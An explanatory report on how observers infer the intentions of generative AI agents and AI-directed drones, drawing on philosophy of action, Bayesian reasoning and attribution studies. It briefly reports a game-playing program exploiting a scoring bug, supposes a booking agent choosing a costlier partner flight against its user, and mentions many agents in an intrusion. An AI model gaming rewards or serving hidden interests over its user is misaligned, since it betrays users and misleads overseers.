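# Recognising the Intentions of Autonomous Agents and AI-Directed Drones

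## What an intention is and how people recognise one

Intention recognition is the task of working out what an agent is trying to do from what it does, what it says and the circumstances. Suppose a parcel drone that has flown the same route for months turns off it one afternoon and heads for an electricity substation. The drone may be taking an indirect route to a new customer, or it may be photographing the site. Its navigation may also have failed, in which case the turn has no purpose. A guard who sees it coming has perhaps a minute to decide, based on its flight path and some knowledge of what usually flies past.

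People judge one another's intentions all day, mostly without noticing, and courts do so slowly, under rules of evidence. They now also have to make these judgements about software agents that run on language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce text of their own) and drones whose software picks a route or a target. Philosophers disagree about whether such machines have intentions at all. Following that disagreement requires a fairly exact idea of what an intention is, because the everyday word covers several things that usually, but not always, occur together.

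### Wanting, predicting and intending

An intention is a commitment to bring something about, which makes it stronger than a desire. A drone operator may want pictures of a substation for years without ever deciding to take them. The operator may also want a week of clear weather, which nobody can sensibly intend.

Telling an intention from a prediction is harder, because the same words can express both. The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) took up this problem in the opening pages of *Intention* and thought that an intuitive grasp of the difference was not enough to build a theory on. Jeff Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31*, illustrates the problem with the sentence "I am going to fail this exam". A student who is making a prediction will support it with evidence, such as having failed every other exam in the course. A student who has decided to fail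 will instead give a reason for wanting to fail, such as annoying the parents. The difference lies in the kind of support the speaker offers, though the line is a little blurred. A student might also answer "because I always do what I want", which looks like evidence, but Speaks points out that it counts as evidence only if the student already intends to fail.

People also talk about intention in three ways, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents as the starting point of the subject. The operator may intend to survey the substation next week, launch the drone with the intention of surveying it, or turn the drone intentionally. An intention for next week is a state that a person can be in while doing nothing about it. An intentional action is something a person does on purpose, rather than by reflex, by accident or as a side effect. The operator turns the drone on purpose,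 but setting off a neighbour's dog with the buzzing is a side effect. Anscombe found it implausible that the word simply has several meanings, as "bank" does. If she is right, a good theory has to explain how the state and the action are related.

Philosophers use the word "intentionality" to mean being about something, which is easily confused with intending to do something. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy introduces the term with the question of what makes a thought about horses rather than sheep. The guard's belief that the substation has a fence is about the fence, so it has intentionality, but the guard doesn't intend anything by it. Intentions are all about something, but they are a minority of the thoughts that are. Showing that a machine's internal states are about the world is therefore not enough to show that the machine intends anything.

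### Anscombe's question

Anscombe proposes that an action is intentional if it makes sense to ask "Why?" about it in a particular sense. Speaks distinguishes three senses of the question. If someone says that the cafeteria is serving french fries, "Why?" may be a request for evidence, and the answer is that the sign said so. If the lights go out, it is a request for a cause, and the answer is a blown fuse. If a man suddenly leaves a lecture, it is a request for his reason, and the answer is that he needed more coffee. Anscombe means the third sense. A leaf's fall from a tree is therefore not intentional, because it has a cause but the leaf had no reason for falling.

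Anscombe then tries to define this sense without using the idea of a reason, by describing when the question doesn't apply. It doesn't apply when people don't know they are doing the thing, or when the movement is involuntary. "Involuntary" is too close to "unintentional" to explain much, so she replaces it with a claim about knowledge. People generally know where their limbs are without looking or relying on a particular sensation, and she calls this knowledge without observation. A woman who gets up to answer a knock has to hear the knock, but she knows without observation that she is opening the door because of it. When a doctor taps her knee and her leg jumps, she doesn't know in that way that the tap caused the jump.

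This fails as a strict definition. A man pressing hard to make ten carbon copies at once may well be making them intentionally, even though he doesn't know whether it is working until he checks. Someone who topples over from dizziness may know by feel that he is falling and why, yet he isn't falling on purpose. Speaks takes from the philosopher Kieran Setiya the weaker principle that anyone who acts intentionally is doing *something* that they believe they are doing. The carbon copies are not a counterexample to this principle, but it doesn't distinguish intentional actions from other actions, because a person can flip a light switch intentionally and unintentionally alert a burglar by doing so.

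The burglar case also shows that a single event usually has many true descriptions, and the agent may have meant only one of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on action, Donald Davidson held that an action is something an agent does that is intentional under some description. The drone's turn might take it round a crane, carry it across the substation's fence line and frighten the pigeons, all at once. The guard needs to find out which of these, if any, was intended.

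### Commitment and plans

The philosopher Michael Bratman's *Two Faces of Intention* (1984) focuses mainly on the state of intending. Many earlier philosophers had treated an intention as a combination of desires and beliefs, roughly wanting to do something and believing that one will. Bratman argued that this leaves out commitment. On his account, intentions are parts of plans, and the plans are partial. An operator who has decided to survey a substation on Thursday may not have thought about altitude, battery or lens. The intention requires the operator to work those out and to set aside options that don't fit, such as a delivery booking for Thursday afternoon. A mere desire to survey the site requires neither, and people can comfortably want incompatible things.

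Bratman argues that a person can do something intentionally without having intended to do that particular thing. He rejects the Simple View, his name for the idea that anyone who does something intentionally must have intended to do it, with an example about video games. A player plays two games at once, one with each hand, and tries to hit a target in each. She knows the games are linked so that she cannot hit both targets, but hitting even one is difficult, so it is sensible to try for both. Suppose she hits the left-hand target. She surely did so intentionally, so on the Simple View she must have intended to hit it. She was trying for the right-hand target in just the same way, so she must have intended to hit that one too. It would then be irrational of her to intend both, since she knew she could not hit both, but there seems to be nothing irrational about her.

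Not all philosophers accept Bratman's case. *Consistency Among Intentions and the 'Simple View'* (2020) agrees that the Simple View is probably false but contends that one of his best-known arguments fails to disprove it. *Disjunctivism about Intending* rejects the idea that intention is a plan-like state, while conceding that most philosophers hold it. It proposes instead that acting with an intention is either doing the thing intentionally or trying and failing to do it, and that the two cases need not share any inner state.

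Whether or not the video game argument works, Bratman's account is useful to someone in the guard's position because it implies that a commitment should show in behaviour over time. If the drone returns after a gust blows it away from the substation, and passes up a shorter way home to do so, that is better evidence of a purpose than its first turn was.

### The machines in question

A generative agent is a language model joined to memory, planning and tools so that it can pursue a task over many steps. Seth Lazar, in *Frontier AI ethics*, describes the language model as the executive centre of a larger system that uses other tools to learn about the world and act on it. Researchers who simulate societies use the term more narrowly and, according to *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, trace it to a 2023 study in which Park and colleagues filled a virtual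 town with simulated people run by language models. This report uses the wider meaning because it covers software that books, buys, writes code and sends messages on someone's behalf.

An AI-directed drone is an uncrewed aircraft whose software, rather than a remote pilot, makes some decisions about route or target. These decisions range from going round a storm to choosing what to hit. Such a drone is an example of what Francis and Karhu call autonomous systems, machines that can alter their behaviour without direct human oversight or control. Self-driving cars and some weapons are other examples. If a remote pilot turned the drone towards the substation, the guard is trying to read the pilot's intention, but if the software made the turn, it is much less clear whose intention the guard is reading, or whether there is one.

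### From behaviour to goal

Anscombe observed that people asked to describe what someone is doing will mostly list intentional actions, such as reading or making tea, usually without having to check. She concluded that an enquiry into intention should begin with what physically takes place, not with the contents of the mind. Speaks objects that she seems to confuse how we find out about a thing with what the thing is. Physicists learn about electrons from blips on a measuring device, but electrons would exist without the blips. The objection seems right, but recognising an intention requires only Anscombe's weaker point that behaviour is evidence of it.

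It is ambiguous evidence, though. A person who moves her head may be agreeing with someone or shaking off an insect. To choose between such readings an observer has to combine two things: how common each purpose is to begin with, and how well each would explain the movement. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, states how to combine them. For a goal $G$ and a piece of behaviour $B$,

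$$P(G \mid B) = \frac{P(B \mid G)\,P(G)}{\sum_i P(B \mid G_i)\,P(G_i)}$$

where the sum runs over every goal the observer is considering.

Say the guard knows that nine in ten drones on this route are making deliveries and one in ten is surveying something. These are the prior probabilities, 0.9 and 0.1. A delivery drone rarely makes a detour like this one, with probability 0.05, while a surveying drone makes one with probability 0.6. (All the figures are invented for the example.) Then

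$$P(\text{surveillance} \mid \text{detour}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.1}{0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.05 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.06}{0.105} \approx 0.57$$

Suppose that, of 1,000 drones, 900 are delivering and 100 are surveying. If 45 of the delivery drones and 60 of the survey drones detour towards the substation, then 60 of the 105 drones that turn are surveying. Seeing a drone turn therefore raises the probability that it is surveying from 0.10 to about 0.57, which is a large increase but still not much above one half.

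The result depends on how likely the guard thinks an ordinary delivery drone is to make the detour. If a new crane has been pushing delivery drones off course, so that they make the detour with probability 0.2, the same turn raises the probability of surveillance only to 0.25. Further behaviour can give the guard stronger evidence. Suppose the original figures hold and the drone then hovers over the transformers. If, among drones that have made the detour, a surveying drone is ten times as likely to hover there as a delivery drone, the probability of surveillance rises to about 0.93.

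The calculation can only divide belief among the possibilities that the guard has thought of, and the two-way version leaves out the failed navigation system. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 drones are faulty, so 20 fewer are making deliveries, and a faulty drone wanders towards the substation with probability 0.9. The probability of surveillance then falls from 0.57 to about 0.49, and there is a probability of about 0.15 that the drone has a fault and its turn was not an intentional action. Both surveillance figures describe the guard's information. The guard is attributing an intention to the drone, and people can attribute an intention where there is none.

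Observers usually estimate the detour probabilities by assuming that an agent pursues its goal fairly sensibly. Software for recognising intentions often makes the same assumption. Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts note in *The structure of intentional action* that many such programs use Bayesian networks, which chain together many calculations of the kind above. They describe a 2018 system by Orseau and colleagues that assesses whether a thing's behaviour is better explained by treating it as an agent, which chooses whatever best serves some goal, or as a device, which turns inputs into outputs by a simple fixed mapping. The system can handle an agent that changes its goal partway, provided this doesn't happen often. Francis Rhys Ward (2024) instead defines the intention with which an agent acts in terms of the reasons for its choice, and uses this definition to infer the intentions of language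 models from their behaviour.

### Where the question came from

A 2025 paper by Frank Martela, a philosopher and psychology researcher at Aalto University in Finland, considers whether generative agents and drones have free will, and treats intention as one of the conditions for it. Its abstract, which appears in Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?*, uses two examples, Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft using a language model, and Spitenik, a fictional assassin drone. Martela argues that nobody can explain the behaviour of either without supposing that it has goals and that its intentions guide what it does. In Aalto University's announcement of the paper, *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, he says the matter is urgent because people are giving such systems more freedom in situations that may be life or death, and moral responsibility may move from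 the developer to the machine.

Pandžić and colleagues took up the question in 2026, crediting Martela with raising it. They write that autonomous agents make intention recognition "a more challenging task and a pressing societal issue". They ask how an observer with only data on an agent and its surroundings could tell whether an action is intentional at all, whereas the guard mostly assumed that the drone intended something and asked what it was. They propose to answer by measuring patterns in the behaviour, without starting from a list of possible goals.

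## Why intentions are harder to read in these machines

The guard at the substation got a probability of 0.57 by assuming that delivery drones make that detour one time in twenty and surveying drones six times in ten. Guards estimate such figures from watching many drones and, when a person is at the controls, from knowing roughly how people pursue their goals. Generative agents and AI-directed drones make both kinds of knowledge less reliable, for several largely separate reasons.

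### Agents unlike their observers

A simple way to work out what someone intends is to imagine doing the same thing oneself. Pandžić and colleagues note that some researchers attribute intention recognition to the mirror neuron system, brain cells that respond both when people perform an action and when they watch someone else perform it. On this account, the observer's brain infers a movement's purpose by partly re-enacting it. Neuroscientists contest this explanation. Pandžić and colleagues add that it relies on members of the same species simulating one another, so even if it is right, it probably won't help anyone detect the intentions of agents that differ greatly from humans.

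People's expectations about movement raise a similar problem. According to *The social brain*, infants expect a moving agent to take the shortest path to its goal. This is presumably why a detour attracts attention. But *Cues to intention bias action perception toward the most efficient trajectory* draws on earlier experiments in which children's and adults' surprise at an inefficient movement depended on whether it looked like an agent's, for instance whether a hand or a ball made it.

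A drone provides some of these cues, since it steers itself and reacts to obstacles. But the shortest path is efficient only for an agent trying to save distance. Route-planning software may minimise battery use, noise over houses or the risk of losing the radio link, and a longer route may be best on all three counts. The guard then mistakes an efficient route for an inefficient one.

### Intentions that nobody wrote down

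With an older kind of agent program, an engineer could have answered the guard's question by inspecting the program's stored data. Belief-desire-intention (BDI) programs store the agent's beliefs, its goals and the actions it has decided on as separate, labelled items. Computer scientists developed these programs from around 1990, drawing on Bratman's account of intentions as commitments.

*The realism of behavioral theory-based vs. non-theory-based AI agents* describes a recent example, a simulation of households during a shortage of infant formula. Each simulated household has beliefs about how serious the shortage is, what stands in its way and what others are doing. Its desire is to get formula, and its intention is the strategy it has picked, such as visiting shops, searching online, turning to a food bank or waiting. The program updates the beliefs as news comes in and then picks a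 strategy again. A household's intention on a given day can be read directly from its current strategy.

The label "intention" doesn't prove much, since a programmer can apply it to anything. On Bratman's account, it would also matter whether the program sticks to the strategy and rules out options that conflict with it. Still, an engineer knows where to look and can check whether it does both.

Unlike a BDI program, a learned system has no set place where its intentions are stored. Developers train a neural network by adjusting its many numerical weights until its outputs are good enough, and they never write in an intention. A generative agent may keep a to-do list in ordinary English that resembles a BDI program's stored intention, but in many such agents the language model chooses each step afresh and nothing forces it to follow the list.

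### Text that sounds like a plan

People also learn what others intend by listening to them, as with the student who gives a reason for wanting to fail an exam. Language models have learned from an enormous amount of such talk. When an accounting agent writes "I'll check the March invoice first, because the last one was wrong", the sentence has the form of an expressed intention, but training on human text would tend to produce such sentences whether or not anything in the system amounts to a commitment.

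By Bayes' rule, evidence supports one hypothesis over another only to the extent that it is more likely under the first. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent announces a check in 90 of every 100 runs in which it goes on to make one, and in 80 of every 100 in which it doesn't. The announcement is then very weak evidence that the agent will make the check, however sincere it sounds. The same caution applies to reasoning traces, the text a model writes as working before it acts. Researchers have to measure the reliability of these traces case by case.

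Users may not discount the words in this way. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* suggests that signs of reasoning, planning and intentional action may lead people to treat a conversational system as a moral agent. A fluent model produces signs of reasoning and planning in almost every answer.

### Several purposes in one machine

Suppose a user asks a generative agent for the cheapest flight to Lisbon. The company that runs the service has told the agent to favour partner airlines. The developer trained the underlying model to produce answers that people rate highly. The agent passes the search to a second agent, tells it to stop after ten queries, and then books a partner airline's flight that costs £40 more than the cheapest one.

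The user, the company, the developer and the agent that gave the search instruction each supplied part of the system's purpose. The purposes that came from people are derived intentions, which a system has only because a designer, owner or user gave them to it, and they conflict. Shea (2025) argues in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* that agency of the kind his title describes requires some unity of purpose as well as the pursuit of goals. If he is right, a system whose purposes are sufficiently mixed may not be a single agent with an intention for anyone to recognise, in which case watching it for longer wouldn't reveal one.

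A purpose can also be spread over many machines. Someone who wants pictures of a whole substation could send twelve drones, each with orders to photograph one stretch of fence. A guard who correctly identifies one drone's task still does not learn the purpose of the whole operation. If each drone might have any of four tasks, the guard has about a minute to consider $4^{12}$ combinations, or nearly 17 million. Software agents can take hundreds of steps in a minute. Hundreds of agents took part in the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

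One response is to have software recognise intentions. Language-model agents deal with one another almost entirely in text, so *Inferring Latent Intentions* (2026) treats the task as a reading test. A model has to form a hypothesis about the hidden intention behind other agents' actions and then reason deductively from it.

A machine observer would be fast enough, but it is less clear that it would be reliable. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that language models match people on static tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want. But it also finds that the connections between how the models represent beliefs and how they plan actions are brittle.

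### The same behaviour fits many goals

Even an observer with unlimited time would have to guess both an agent's goal and how competently the agent pursues it, and different combinations can fit the same behaviour. For example, developers once trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The boat never finished the course, because the program had found a bug that let it run up a high score by crashing round in circles. Someone watching the screen might conclude that the program was trying to win the race and was very bad at it, when it was in fact collecting points very effectively.

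Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, who mention the boat, prove how bad this problem is. They describe an agent with three objects. The policy $\pi$ is everything the agent would do, one action for each situation. The reward function $R$ scores each action in each situation by how much the agent values it. The planner $p$ is whatever turns the reward function into a policy, and it contains all the agent's skill, bias and stupidity. A planner and a reward function together explain the behaviour if

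$$p(R) = \pi$$

Their first theorem is that for any policy $\pi$ and any reward function, some planner makes this equation true. The proof is to let $p$ be the planner that outputs $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any goal.

The obvious reply is that such a planner is absurd, and that a sensible observer prefers simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't work. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the thing. For any planner $p$ they define its opposite, $-p$, which treats every reward function as if it had the reverse sign, so that $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. It follows that

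$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

A drone that aims to see the substation and is good at it therefore flies the same route as one that aims to avoid seeing it and is perfectly bad at avoiding it. The second description is almost as simple as the first, because it needs only a couple of extra minus signs.

The planner that ignores its reward function is even simpler, because it needs little more than a description of the behaviour, which any explanation must include. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with informal arguments, that the explanation a reasonable person would give is more complicated than these, because it must specify each of the agent's biases and how strong it is. The results also assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language that makes any chosen explanation short.

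More data doesn't help either, because the proofs already assume that the observer knows the whole policy. A counterfactual test, which examines what the agent would have done in different circumstances, can reveal more of the policy, but the observer still needs some assumption about the planner to infer a goal from it.

Strictly, a reward function represents what an agent values, which is closer to a desire than to an intention. But the one-line proof also holds if $R$ stands for a commitment.

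All this applies to people as much as to machines, and Armstrong and Mindermann were writing about how a machine could learn what humans want. Yet people constantly judge one another's goals, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that they could not have learned these from observation alone. The agreement has limits, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviours in systematically different ways.

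The explanations that those assumptions rule out become realistic with machines. A drone on a preprogrammed route flies the same path regardless of any goal, and the right conclusion is that it has no goal of its own, whereas it would be very odd for a commuter to walk the same streets each morning whatever she wanted. A programmer who gets one sign wrong can also build a machine that reliably achieves the opposite of its goal, which people almost never do.

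The theorem applies only to observers who know nothing about the planner. Engineers with the source code, the training objective or data from a few thousand test flights know something about it, and sometimes a great deal, but the guard has none of this information.

### The detour again

The planner was hidden in the guard's arithmetic all along. The probability that a delivery drone makes the detour is an average over the kinds of route-planning software it might be running:

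$$P(\text{detour} \mid \text{delivery}) = \sum_p P(\text{detour} \mid \text{delivery}, p)\,P(p)$$

The figure of 0.05 came from drones with familiar software. Suppose the delivery company now installs an unfamiliar route planner that makes such detours on deliveries with probability 0.4, and nothing else changes. Then

$$P(\text{surveillance} \mid \text{detour}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.1}{0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.06}{0.42} \approx 0.14$$

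Of 1,000 drones, 60 surveying drones and 360 delivery drones now turn towards the substation, so the probability that a turning drone is surveying is about 0.14. A guard who hasn't heard about the new software will still put it at 0.57, about four times too high. A guard who has heard a rumour, and thinks it equally likely that the company has or hasn't installed the software, should average the chances that a delivery drone turns under the old and new software, 0.05 and 0.4, which puts the probability of surveying at about 0.23. If the new planner made detours on deliveries as often as surveying drones do, the turn would be no evidence of surveying and the probability would stay at 0.10.

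Watching the drone for longer helps less than it did before. Hovering over the transformers was ten times as likely for a surveying drone as for a delivery drone. If that ratio still held, seeing the drone hover there would raise the probability that it is surveying from 0.14 to about 0.63. But the guard learned that ratio from the old software too. For all the guard knows, delivery drones with the new planner hover whenever they are waiting for a gap in air traffic.

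### What people see in machines

People rarely do this arithmetic, and experiments show that they attribute intentions on very little evidence. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed participants a short animated film of moving triangles and other shapes. *When robots appear to have a mind* (van der Woerdt and Haselager, 2019) recounts that the participants told long stories about the shapes and gave them personalities. *The social brain* describes the effect as highly robust.

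Simple robots produce something similar. In one experiment in *Attribution of Selfhood Based on Simple Behavioral Cues*, participants watched 6- to 11-second videos of a robot moving among white boxes. In one set of five videos, the robot always stopped in the narrow gap between two neighbouring boxes. In the other set, it stopped beside one of the more distant boxes, at an unremarkable spot. Participants then rated the robot's behaviour and how much of a mind it seemed to have.

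*When less is more*, a follow-up paper on this series of experiments, reports that participants reliably noticed the trait the researchers had built in. Building in most of the traits also raised participants' ratings of traits the researchers hadn't changed. Stopping in the same gap every time is fair evidence that a robot has a destination. Participants credited the robots with other traits too, though the behaviour is not evidence of much else.

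People who attribute intentions to a triangle go well beyond their own concept of intention, because they can't see everything that concept requires. *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior* describes a model of the concept that researchers built from people's own ratings and definitions. According to the model, people call behaviour intentional only if they see a desire for an outcome, a belief that the action will lead to it, an intention to perform the action, the skill to do so and an awareness of doing it.

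People use better evidence when they have it. Bigelow and Ullman (2025), in *People Evaluate Agents Based on the Algorithms That Drive Their Behavior*, showed 598 participants pairs of maze-solving agents together with the programs that drove them, and asked which program was better. The choices suggest that people care about how a program works, not just how well the agent did in the maze. Outside the laboratory, people usually cannot see the program. Robot designers can make intentions easier to read by giving a machine a human shape, but many systems have no body. *Perceiving Intentions in Artificial Agents*, a doctoral project at Utrecht University, investigates when people perceive intentions in such systems from their behaviour alone.

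### Guilty robots

Psychologists can also study how people attribute intentions to machines by looking at blame, because people usually blame an agent according to what they think it knew and wanted. Kneer and Stuart (2021), in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, proposed that people blame AI systems because they think the systems are capable of mens rea, the mental element of a crime. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, tested this idea on 513 Americans recruited online.

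Each participant read one version of a story about Jarvis, who manages potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was a human employee, a company or a robot with artificial intelligence "which can make its own decisions". The story said either that Jarvis knew about the pollution or that Jarvis didn't. It ended either with a dry season in which many people fell ill or with heavy rain and no one harmed. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how wrong the action was, how much blame Jarvis deserved, and whether Jarvis knew about the pollution and wanted it.

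The table gives effect sizes as partial eta squared, roughly the share of variation in the ratings that a factor explains after setting the other factors aside.

| Rating | Human, company or robot | Knew or didn't know | Harm or no harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 0.001 (not significant) | 0.189 | 0.018 |
| Blame | 0.038 | 0.219 | 0.002 (not significant) |
| Knowledge | not significant | 0.574 | not significant |
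| Desire | not significant | 0.132 | not significant |

Participants' judgments depended heavily on what Jarvis knew and hardly at all on what Jarvis was made of. Stuart and Kneer also checked whether people meant it literally when they said that Jarvis knew something. They asked participants how much they agreed with four statements: that Jarvis knew, that Jarvis "knew" in quotation marks, that Jarvis had information and that Jarvis was aware. Participants didn't prefer the weaker wordings for the robot, which they should have done if they had been speaking loosely.

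There are two reasons to be careful with this result. Participants read in the story that the robot knew, so those who agreed were partly just accepting the story. The ratings also measure knowledge and desire, not intention. Pollution was a side effect of growing potatoes, and even when Jarvis knew about it, the average participant tended to disagree that Jarvis wanted it, whether Jarvis was a person or a machine. The experiment is good evidence that people will call a robot reckless. A separate study by Kneer, which Stuart and Kneer summarise, provides more direct evidence about intention. In that study, people were as willing to ascribe an intention to deceive to a robot as to a human.

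Other studies they review give mixed results on whether people judge machines and humans alike. Malle, Magar and Scheutz described a decision about whether to launch a missile strike, made by an autonomous drone, an AI controlling a drone or a human. Participants judged the same decision equally wrong in each case. In several studies, though, people blamed humans more for acting and machines more for failing to act. Banks found that participants attributed mental states to robots and humans equally on indirect tests, but when asked outright whether a particular robot had a mind, about 60% said no.

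People respond to language models in the same way. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites a 2024 study by Colombatto and Fleming in which most of a representative sample of Americans attributed some degree of experience to ChatGPT, and frequent users attributed more. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) used videos that introduced language models as machines, tools or companions. As its title indicates, the companion framing changed what people thought the models could do. The models were the same in every video, so attributions that change with the introduction are poor evidence about the system.

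### Too much intention and too little

People tend to see too much intention when a machine moves towards a particular spot, responds to them or talks well. Still, the only practical way to predict a machine is often to treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance. Someone who thinks of a scheduling assistant as trying to tidy up the week will mostly know what to expect without reading any code. Predictions go wrong when the observer assumes that a machine with a goal also has the rest of a human mind. Stuart and Kneer note that people will mispredict a robot if it can't do something that any human with the same objective would naturally do.

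Seeing too much intention in a machine also affects who gets the blame. Stuart and Kneer report that the more people blame an AI system, the less they blame its owners, users and designers. Actual harm may counteract this shift. Participants blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when rain prevented any harm, perhaps because real victims made them look for a responsible human. The effect was only just significant when the robot was described as knowing of the risk (p = 0.047) and was not significant when it wasn't, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

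The opposite error is more likely when a system has no face or voice, or when observers assume that software can only follow its programming. In *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas*, participants saw more moral agency in human drivers than in AI drivers, and the paper suggests that people who see little moral agency in an AI may come to assume that it can only follow its programming. That assumption is misleading for learned systems. Nobody programmed the CoastRunners boat to go round in circles, and an engineer who blamed a steering fault would have looked for the cause in the wrong place. An observer who dismisses each odd action as a glitch will also fail to notice when a system is persistently working towards a goal, and will block one route without expecting the system to try another.

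How much evidence an observer should demand depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose the guard can send out a patrol, and that ignoring a surveying drone costs $C_m$ while chasing an innocent delivery costs $C_f$. Sending the patrol is worthwhile if

$$P(\text{surveillance}) > \frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m}$$

If ignoring a surveying drone is five times as bad as chasing a delivery drone, the threshold for sending a patrol is about 0.17. A guard who still believes the old probability of 0.57 will send one, but a guard who knows about the new route planner, and so puts the probability at 0.14, will not. If ignoring a surveying drone is ten times as bad, the threshold drops to about 0.09 and both guards should send a patrol.

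## The view that generative agents and drones already have intentions

The guard's calculation includes the probability that the drone is surveying the substation, and surveying is something an agent does for a purpose. The guard may use "surveying" only as shorthand for a pattern of flight, but some philosophers would take it literally. They hold that if a machine is best explained by crediting it with beliefs and goals, observers have good reason to think that it has them. Martela argues this way, combining Daniel Dennett's idea about prediction with the philosopher Christian List's definition of free will.

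### The intentional stance

Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what a thing will do. An observer taking the physical stance uses the laws of physics and the condition of the thing's parts, for example to predict that a drone with a dead battery will fall. An observer taking the design stance assumes that the thing will work as its makers designed it to. Someone who knows no electronics can predict that a drone will turn round when it loses its radio link, if they know it is designed to fly home. The intentional stance does not require knowledge of the design either.

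Dennett set out the steps in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). The observer treats the thing as a rational agent, then works out what it ought to believe given its surroundings and what it ought to want given its purpose. The observer then predicts that it will do whatever would best serve those wants if those beliefs were true. Suppose a crane stands between a parcel drone with a forward camera and the house it is heading for. The drone ought to believe that the crane is there and want to reach the house. There is more room on the left, so the guard predicts that it will go left. The guard can do this in a second or two without seeing the drone's code, and can revise the prediction just as fast if the crane swings round.

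Dennett counts anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance as an intentional system by definition, so nobody needs to find anything more inside it.

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, keeps Dennett's method but thinks many people will find this definition too dependent on the observer. List treats success from the intentional stance as evidence that a thing is an agent, much as physicists believe in gravity because theories that include it explain how things move. On this view, an observer could predict a drone very well from the intentional stance and still be wrong to think it an agent, a possibility that Dennett's definition rules out.

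### List's three conditions

List's subject is free will, which he defines as a combination of three capacities:

- intentional agency, the ability to act in a goal-directed way on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires
- alternative possibilities, meaning more than one course of action that the agent could take
- causal control, which an agent has if its intentional states make the difference to what it does

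A competent adult who signs a contract normally has all three, but someone who causes harm while sleepwalking does not, and judges treat the two cases differently.

List defines beliefs and desires broadly. A belief represents how things are, and a desire represents a state to bring about or ranks several such states. A route planner with a map and a destination arguably has both. Neither a belief nor a desire is an intention in Bratman's sense, because an agent can want to reach a house without committing to any way of getting there.

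Intentions enter through causal control. List gives the example of raising his arm to vote "yes" in a committee. His intention to vote that way is a difference-making cause of the movement if two things are true:

1. Without the intention, he would not have raised his arm.
2. With the intention, in other similar circumstances, he would still have raised it.

The exact state of his brain fails the first test, because he would still have raised his arm if one neuron had fired slightly differently. Likewise, the parcel drone would still have turned towards the house if a voltage in its processor had been slightly different, but not if its destination had been different. Someone who wanted to send it elsewhere would therefore change its destination.

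Dennett (2019), in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, also uses a drone to explain control. The drone can move left, right, up and down, and can yaw, pitch and roll. The operator can control a movement only if the remote controller has a button, knob or joystick for it. In an AI-directed drone, software does some of the operator's work, and List's tests help establish whether a goal explains what the software does.

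Alternative possibilities look harder to find in software, because a deterministic program's exact state fixes what it does next. List replies that what is possible depends on the level of description. Let $s$ be the complete state of a drone's computer, $f(s)$ the one state that can follow it, and $\sigma(s)$ a coarser description of that state, such as "approaching the crane with half the battery left". The outcomes that are possible given a coarse description $m$ are then

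$$\text{Next}(m) = \{\sigma(f(s)) : \sigma(s) = m\}$$

Many exact states fit the description of the drone approaching the crane. If the software turns the drone left in some of them and right in others, $\text{Next}(m)$ contains both turns, even though each exact state leads to only one.

By this standard, even a rolling die has alternative possibilities, since it has six possible results at the level at which people talk about dice. Yet nobody thinks that it chooses one. List avoids the problem by requiring that the best explanation of the thing treats it as an agent. He argues that explaining something this way already means assuming that it has options, evaluates them and picks one. This excludes the die, but it also makes alternative possibilities hardly a separate test, because any machine that qualifies as an intentional agent automatically has them. Most of the argument therefore depends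 on whether the machine is an agent.

### Voyager and Spitenik

*Artificial intelligence and free will* (Martela, 2025) adopts these conditions and argues that Voyager and Spitenik meet them. Voyager plays Minecraft, an open-ended game in which players gather materials, make tools and build things. According to *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* (2023), its long-term goal is "discovering as many diverse things as possible". *Voyager* (2023), the paper that introduced the agent, describes an "automatic curriculum" that proposes new tasks as the agent explores, whereas earlier language-model planners split a task into subgoals by following Minecraft recipes. The language model writes a short program for each task, the agent runs it, and the model revises it if it fails. Voyager saves working programs in a skill library. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed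 reasoning* finds the same loop of setting a goal, planning, acting, reflecting and revising in other agents of the period.

Voyager has features that correspond to each of List's conditions. For intentional agency, the current task, such as collecting iron, serves as a goal, and the agent's record of its surroundings and possessions serves as a set of beliefs. Voyager has alternative possibilities because it could attempt many tasks next and write many programs for each. For causal control, the language model writes a different program if the task changes from collecting iron to cooking meat, or if the task stays the same but a lake blocks the way to the iron.

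Spitenik is a fictional assassin drone that Aalto University describes as having the cognitive functions of today's uncrewed aircraft. Its goal is to kill a particular person, and it has beliefs about where that person is. It has alternatives if it can choose between routes or wait for a better moment to strike. It has control if it follows its target to another building and would have flown somewhere else if its orders had named someone else.

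Martela calls these machines' free will functional because an observer judges it from the outside, by asking what best explains their behaviour. He doesn't claim that either machine is conscious or has physical free will, which would require its intentions to alter the chain of physical causes. The distinction applies to people too, since a neuroscientist may believe that earlier brain states fix every human decision and still have to assume that a colleague makes choices to make sense of them.

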